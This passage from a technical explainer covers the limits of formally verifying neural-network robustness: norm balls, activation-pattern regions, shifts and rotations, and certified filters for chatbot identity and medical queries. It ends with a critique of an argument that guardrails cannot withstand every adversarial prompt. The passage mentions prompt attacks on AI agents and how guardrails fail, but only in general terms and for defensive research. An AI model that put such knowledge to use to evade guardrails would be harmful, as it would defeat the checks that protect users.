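A proof for a test image applies to a new image only if it lies in the same ball. The balls cover almost none of the input space. Under L∞ with ε = 0.1, each pixel of an MNIST digit can vary over a range of at most 0.2, so one ball fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space. Balls around all 70,000 images in the dataset would fill at most 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because almost all of the space is noise that no digit classifier needs to handle.

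A fairer test is to count the real digit images inside the balls. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit and found that the smallest was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of radius 0.05 around every training image contained none of the test images.

Enlarging the balls would not solve this. Geng and colleagues took one test image of a 1, found the closest training image, and searched around that training image for adversarial examples. The network misclassified an input only 0.2 from the training image, much closer than the test image was. A ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would have included this input, so the property would have been false there.

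### Regions defined by neuron activations

Geng and colleagues replaced the balls with regions defined by the network's internal units, or neurons. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero. For each digit, the method builds an activation pattern from the training images:

1. Run every training image of the digit through the network and count how often each neuron is active.
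2. Put a neuron on the "active" list if it was active for at least a share δ of the images.
3. Put it on the "inactive" list if it was active for at most 1 − δ of them.
4. Leave all other neurons unconstrained.

An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its required state. A verifier tries to prove that the network gives the digit's label to every such input, however far the input is from any training image.

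Lowering δ makes the region smaller, because it adds neurons to the lists. For example, a neuron that is active for 98 per cent of the 1s is unconstrained at δ = 0.99 but must be active at δ = 0.95. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1.

| δ | Images of a 1, out of 1,135 | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
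| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. The region contains 84 per cent of the test images of 1s, while the balls contain none. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images have the pattern for their own digit, and 24 have the pattern for another digit.

The 84 per cent figure applies only to the digit 1. For other digits, most of the reported proofs combine the pattern with a ball, so they cover only inputs that satisfy both conditions. For one image of a 9, Marabou found an input within 0.3 that followed the pattern for 9 but the network classified as a 4. So the pattern for 9 does not guarantee the class by itself, although 82 per cent of the test 9s follow it.

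Geng and colleagues tried seven CIFAR-10 images that had adversarial examples at competition radii. With patterns at δ = 0.9 and a ball of radius 0.12, Marabou proved robustness for three of them. Each proof ruled out only one other class, but the full property requires ruling out all nine.

Unlike a ball, a pattern's guarantee can exclude inputs very close to a test image, and an attacker can still use those. The adversarial example at distance 0.2 lies outside the new region, but the network still misclassifies it. Like MaRVeL's boxes, the region comes from the network itself, so the proof does not show that a person would see a 1 everywhere in it.

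Later work looked for patterns with fewer constraints, which give a larger region. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from a pattern one by one and kept each removal if the verifier could still complete the proof. They illustrated this on an ACAS Xu aircraft network, for head-on encounters in which the correct advice is to turn weakly left.

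| Specification | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each point | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern from the entire region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

When an input consists of only a few numbers, even balls cover a noticeable share of the region. The two best patterns, however, required data from the whole region in advance, which is available for an aircraft controller but not for photographs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team could only estimate a minimal pattern from adversarial examples, because no verifier could check a network that large.

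### Why robustness cannot hold everywhere

One might hope to avoid the coverage problem by requiring stability around every possible input:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

No classifier that uses at least two classes can keep its label constant within ε of every point in a connected input space, for any positive ε. Suppose it labels one MNIST image 7 and another 1. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the two images are at most 1 apart under L∞. With ε = 0.1, ten equal steps along the straight line between them each cover a distance of at most ε. The label changes from 7 to 1 along the way, so at least one step must change it, and the requirement fails at the point where that step starts. The same argument works for a smaller ε with more steps.

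The same argument works for stored images if ε allows at least one grey level of change per pixel. It holds even for a perfect classifier, which must still have a boundary somewhere between a 7 and a 1, and inputs next to that boundary cannot be robust.

### Confidence conditions and abstaining

A weaker global requirement leaves out inputs near the boundary. One version applies only where the classifier's confidence c(x) is above a threshold κ:

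∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ c(x) > κ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

A classifier can satisfy this because it may be unsure between the classes. Two inputs that it confidently assigns to different classes must then be more than 2ε apart, for the same reason that differently labelled samples must be under the label form.

For the linear classifier from earlier sections, with score g(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, an L∞ change of size 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.3. If confidence is the distance of the score from zero and κ = 0.3, the global requirement holds for every pair of inputs. The excluded band, where the score lies between −0.3 and 0.3, covers about 28 per cent of the unit square. At ε = 0.01, the corresponding band covers 3 per cent.

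The threshold has a clear meaning here because the largest possible change in the score is known. In an ordinary network, high confidence can disappear over a tiny distance. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 at the image to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

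Another approach is to let the classifier abstain. GloRo adds an extra class to the network and gives it the score of the second-highest class plus √2 · L · ε. If the margin is too small to certify the input at radius ε, the extra class wins and the network abstains. Training includes the extra class, so the network learns to avoid abstaining on the training examples.

With this rule, two inputs within ε of each other can never receive different ordinary labels. If the classifier outputs "7" at x, the certificate guarantees that 7 has the highest score throughout the ball around x, so at any other point in the ball the classifier can only output "7" or abstain. An attacker can still force it to abstain. In the linear example with ε = 0.1, the classifier labels the sample (0.5, 0.5), which has score 0.5, but moving the sample to (0.4, 0.4) lowers the score to 0.2 and the classifier abstains.

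A classifier can trivially satisfy both weakened requirements by never being confident or always abstaining, so a useful report must also give the share of test inputs that receive a correct, certified answer. For GloRo, this share is the certified accuracy at ε, so showing that the global guarantee is useful still requires a labelled test set.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

A certificate computed at run time avoids the coverage gap because its ball is centred on the new input. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant can be certified fast enough for this.

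A certificate still helps if an attacker has already modified the input. Suppose the attacker changed an original image x̂ by at most ε, and the network's prediction is certified within radius ε of the received image x. Then x̂ lies in the certified ball around x, so the network gives both images the same class and the attack has not changed the answer. If the network misclassifies the original, however, it also misclassifies x, and the certificate does not reveal the error.

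A system that rejects every image with a smaller certificate will turn away some harmless ones. Users of the hair-loss network could expect a correct answer, certified at 36/255, for about 64 per cent of similar images. The other 36 per cent would include uncertified answers and certified answers that are wrong.

No useful Lipschitz constant is known for most existing networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies a similar rejection rule to these networks by estimating how fast the scores change near each input. The guarantee is a full proof if the global constant is known exactly, and a conditional one if the estimate is at least as large as the true local value. Otherwise the evidence is only experimental. In tests on ImageNet, the rule rejected at least 99 per cent of adversarial examples, but the paper counts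 a rejection as certified only where the condition on the estimate has been checked.

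## Attacks that the radius leaves out

The specification constrains only inputs near a test sample, but an attacker may be free to use inputs further away. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can take it far outside the usual L∞ ball, although a person still sees the same object. Researchers can replace the ball with a set of shifts, rotations or patches, because they can describe these sets exactly. They can't describe most realistic attacks exactly, and open-ended text tasks also have no fixed correct answer.

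### A shift of one pixel

An MNIST image of a 1 might have a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. Shifting the image one pixel to the right turns the left column of the stroke black and the column just beyond its right edge white. Forty pixels change, each by the full scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is therefore 1, the largest possible between valid images, and the L2 distance is √40, about 6.3.

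Enlarging the ball can't solve this problem, because an L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image, including every picture of a 7.

Away from the border, the L∞ distance between an image and a copy shifted by one pixel is the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in the direction of the shift. At a radius of 8/255, a shifted photograph leaves the ball if any two such neighbours differ by more than eight levels, as they do at almost any sharp edge. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Position*, a paper on whether certificates make models secure, that norm-based limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

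### Replacing the ball with another set

The implication can use any set of altered inputs in place of the ball:

∀x: x ∈ S(x̂) ⇒ f(x) = y

Here S(x̂) is the set of altered versions of the sample x̂. If S(x̂) is the ball of radius ε, the property is the label form. If S(x̂) consists of all shifts of x̂ by up to k whole pixels horizontally and vertically, it has (2k + 1)² members. With k = 3 there are 49 images, so a program can prove the property by running the classifier on each one.

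Rotations form an infinite set, but a single number, the angle θ, determines each member:

∀θ: |θ| ≤ α ⇒ f(rotate(x̂, θ)) = y

A specification for rotations sets a maximum angle, α, instead of a radius. It must also state how to compute the new pixel values, because rotated pixels fall between the original ones. With linear interpolation, rotating the image by one degree moves a sharp edge ten pixels from the centre by up to 0.17 pixels, which can change a pixel on that edge by 0.17. The rotated image can therefore fall outside an L∞ ball of radius 0.1.

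One way to prove the property for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way is to divide the range into 200 steps of 0.1 degrees. For each step, a program computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. This gives 200 small boxes, which an ordinary verifier can check one by one. Together the boxes contain every permitted rotation, so proving the property for all 200 is enough. They also contain images that are not rotations of the sample, so a counterexample may be irrelevant. Narrower steps reduce this problem but require more proofs.

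A patch attack changes only the pixels in one small square of the image, but by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign would. The side length of the square replaces the radius. A 5 × 5 patch has 24² = 576 possible positions on an MNIST image. For each position, 25 pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and the other 759 stay fixed, so a verifier has 576 boxes to check.

A larger range of angles or a larger patch includes all the smaller changes, just as a larger ball contains the smaller ones, so each sample has a critical angle and a critical patch size. Someone must still check that the label stays correct for every change in the set, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

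These versions depend on having an exact formula for the change. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, observes that practical changes to a scene come from rain, fog or people altering it. It adds that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no exact formula. An engineer could write a formula that imitates fog, but a proof would cover only the imitation, which may differ from real fog.

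### The criticism that small changes are unrealistic

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences against small changes to the input study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They direct this criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and exempt some earlier work on spam and malware in which researchers justified the limits they placed on the attacker.

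One example is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a program that detects copyrighted video. Viewers want to see the match but don't mind obvious cropping or a larger background, so the attacker has no reason to keep the altered video's pixel values close to the original's.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of freedom that an attacker might have:

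| Kind of attack | Must start from a given input | Limit on what the attacker submits |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | yes | nobody can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving change | yes | it keeps the content, such as the boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | it seems genuine to a person |
| Content-constrained input | no | it contains something required, such as working malware |
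| Unconstrained input | no | none |

A small norm ball approximates the first kind. For the content-preserving kind, a specification would need a formula for "shows the same boxing match", which is as hard to write as a formula for "cat". If the attacker needs no starting point, there is no sample x̂ to draw a ball around. The requirement for content-constrained pictures of cats is then "whenever x shows a cat, f(x) = cat", which is the requirement that researchers adopted the ball to avoid. The criticism gives good reason to doubt that a proof over a small ball makes a system secure, but it doesn't provide a more realistic property that a verifier could check.

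Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate guarantees only that the class stays the same, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can have one.

They worry that people who deploy a certified model may consider it secure and leave out other protections, although a real attacker need not stay within the certified distance. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because certificates give an attacker information about where adversarial examples can and cannot be.

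### The small ball as a minimum requirement

Defenders of the small ball can reply that it is a precise minimum test. If an attacker can use any input in a set S that contains the ball, an adversarial example in the ball is also in S, so a classifier that fails in the ball can't be robust over S. For instance, the person streaming the boxing match can change every colour value by one or two levels as well as crop the picture. A detection program that fails under such tiny changes is vulnerable to this attacker, even if cropping would have been easier.

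The reply depends on S containing the ball, which the set of shifts does not. Two simple detectors for the white stroke show that robustness to shifts and robustness in the ball are independent:

- The first adds up the brightness of all the pixels and reports a digit if the total is above 30. The stroke has a total of 40, and any shift that keeps it inside the frame leaves this unchanged. But lowering every white pixel by ε reduces the total by 40ε, so the detector fails under L∞ once ε reaches 0.25.
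- The second reads a single pixel in the left column of the stroke and reports a digit if its value is above 0.5. It is robust in every L∞ ball with a radius below 0.5, but shifting the image one pixel to the right makes that pixel black and the detector fails.

An attacker who alters a physical object may be unable to control tiny changes to every pixel a camera records. A failure within the radius is therefore stronger evidence of vulnerability for digital files than for objects in front of a camera. Even for files, testing within the radius may miss the attack that matters most. If cropping a video already gets it past a program that detects illegal streams, making the program robust to tiny changes won't stop those streams.

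### Counting edits in text

Edit distance is a simple measure of distance for text. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another, so the radius is a whole number of edits. If only lower-case letters and spaces are allowed, 823 strings lie within one edit of "are you a robot", including the original, and a program can run a classifier on all of them. A few hundred thousand strings lie within two edits, which is still feasible for a fast classifier.

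Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Adding "no " to the start of "pain when straightening knee" takes three character edits and reverses the meaning. The questions "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are many edits apart, but a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine should treat them alike. Both examples come from *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify programs that process human language.

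Another approach lets each word change to any substitute on a fixed list. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five substitutes, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, so interval bounds can cover all the versions at once. However, a substitution may change the correct label. In their review of earlier work, Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

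### Distance between sentence embeddings

An embedding is a function, usually computed by a language model, that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Ideally, it places sentences with similar meanings close together. A classifier can take these numbers as input, and a verifier can check a ball around an embedded sentence as it would around an image.

Every point in an image ball with valid pixel values is an image, but most points in an embedding ball correspond to no sentence. A proof about an embedding ball can therefore cover infinitely many points but hardly any text. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the "embedding gap". They also use the term when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

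They studied two filters that a chatbot might need. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries that the chatbot should not answer. Each filter was a small network that received 30 numbers for each sentence. The experiment had four steps:

1. Draw a cube with a fixed L∞ radius around each of the 3,400 identity questions and 989 medical queries in the training data.
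2. As an alternative, alter each sentence in several ways, for example by changing words or rephrasing it, and draw a box around the embeddings of all its versions. (The team rotated the axes first so that the boxes would fit more tightly.)
3. Use a verifier to check whether the filter gives the required class throughout each region.
4. Generate further variants of the training sentences and count how many fall inside any region.

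They used the verifiers Marabou, which is complete, and ERAN, which is faster but incomplete. The table gives the results for filters trained in the ordinary way.

| Filter | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Identity | cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Identity | box around word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
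| Medical | cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no variants. The 989 small medical cubes together contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. The larger cubes contain many more, but most of their proofs fail. More proofs succeed for the boxes than for the larger cubes, and the boxes also contain more variants, though hardly any more for the medical filter.

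The last column overstates the coverage because it includes variants in regions where the proof failed. The variants also came from the training sentences, through many of the same kinds of alteration the team used to build the boxes, so questions that users write themselves may fall inside the boxes less often.

Casadio and colleagues then trained the medical filter against the worst points that PGD found in the boxes around rephrasings. After this training, Marabou verified 82.24 per cent of these boxes, up from 61.57 per cent. A third verifier, αβ-CROWN, verified 88.41 per cent of them for the same filter.

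A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. The team asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions. One judged the original label wrong for 20 per cent of them and the other for 24 per cent, although they often disagreed about which ones.

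In a separate test, the team generated variants of sentences that were not identity questions or medical queries and looked for them in the verified regions. At most 3 of the 3,400 identity regions contained one, and none of the medical regions did. The test misses some errors because it doesn't count rephrasings of identity questions that lost their original meaning. If one of these rephrasings helped to define a region, a proof for that region requires the classifier to give the rephrasing the wrong class.

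### What is missing for open-ended text

A language model that writes replies doesn't choose from a short list of classes. By analogy with the label form, a specification might read:

∀p: p ∈ P(p̂) ⇒ acceptable(g(p))

Here p̂ is a reference prompt, P(p̂) is a set of variants of it, and g(p) is the model's reply to the prompt p. Three parts of the original specification have no agreed counterpart:

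- **A fixed label.** Many different replies to a prompt can be right, so "acceptable" has to replace the single class y. Nobody can define it with a formula. *Science of Safe AI* notes that safety for chatbots is less well defined than for robots and depends on context.
- **An agreed distance.** Neither the number of edits nor the distance between embeddings reliably tracks meaning.
- **A bounded set of prompts.** Users can send anything that fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They don't have to start from a reference prompt.

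A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text it reads, has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof, since verifiers handle balls with far more images by computing bounds for whole regions. The harder problem is to find regions of text that contain the right prompts and in which the same replies are acceptable for every prompt.

The output of many language models is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable reply one time and an unacceptable one the next. A specification must either hold the random choices fixed or limit the probability of an unacceptable reply.

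A filter in front of the model avoids some of these problems because it has only two classes. The medical filter's 88.41 per cent is a certified result for such a filter. It is limited to the 989 boxes, whose average volume equals that of a cube with an L∞ radius of about 0.06 in the 30-number embedding space. The proofs don't cover queries outside the boxes, the embedding model that produces the 30 numbers, or what the chatbot writes if a query gets past the filter.

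A separate filter also worked better in practice. When Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna to refuse medical queries itself, its F1 score, which penalises both missed queries and false alarms, was 64 per cent. A small filter with ordinary training scored 94 per cent. Vicuna is an old model, and newer chatbots would probably follow the instruction more reliably, but that would not prove them robust.

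### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers all possible prompts instead of a bounded region. Guardrails are the rules and programs that stop an AI system from answering forbidden prompts. Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The next month, NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented it as a mathematical proof.

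The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. It uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because a forbidden prompt can always be made longer and remain forbidden.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
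3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for its other instructions. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify such a proof for any x.

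For example, storing n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. If the other instructions take 10,000 bits, the search program is about a hundredth as long as it would have to be if the statement were true.

This shows that the checker can't prove a certain truth about the length of the programs that output x. That truth doesn't concern whether x is forbidden, so Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. The search program in the third step even has to recognise forbidden prompts to go through them.

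A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to the conclusion as stated, because it is a single finite rule and no adversarial prompt can get past it. Such a guardrail is useless, like a classifier that always returns the same class, so a valid impossibility theorem would have to require that the guardrail let harmless prompts through.

Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, whose context windows limit the length of a prompt. The set of prompts is then finite, so in principle a table could list the correct decision for each one, though it would be far too large to build.

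The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the certified result for the medical filter. The verifier proved that the filter's class stays the same within particular boxes, while Vassilev's conclusion is about every prompt that anyone could write. The proof doesn't cover queries outside the boxes, but the theorem doesn't establish that one of them must defeat the filter.

Experience supports the practical warning better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites research from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST accordingly describes a defence in which developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This defence doesn't depend on a proof of robustness, and it aims to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers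 have.
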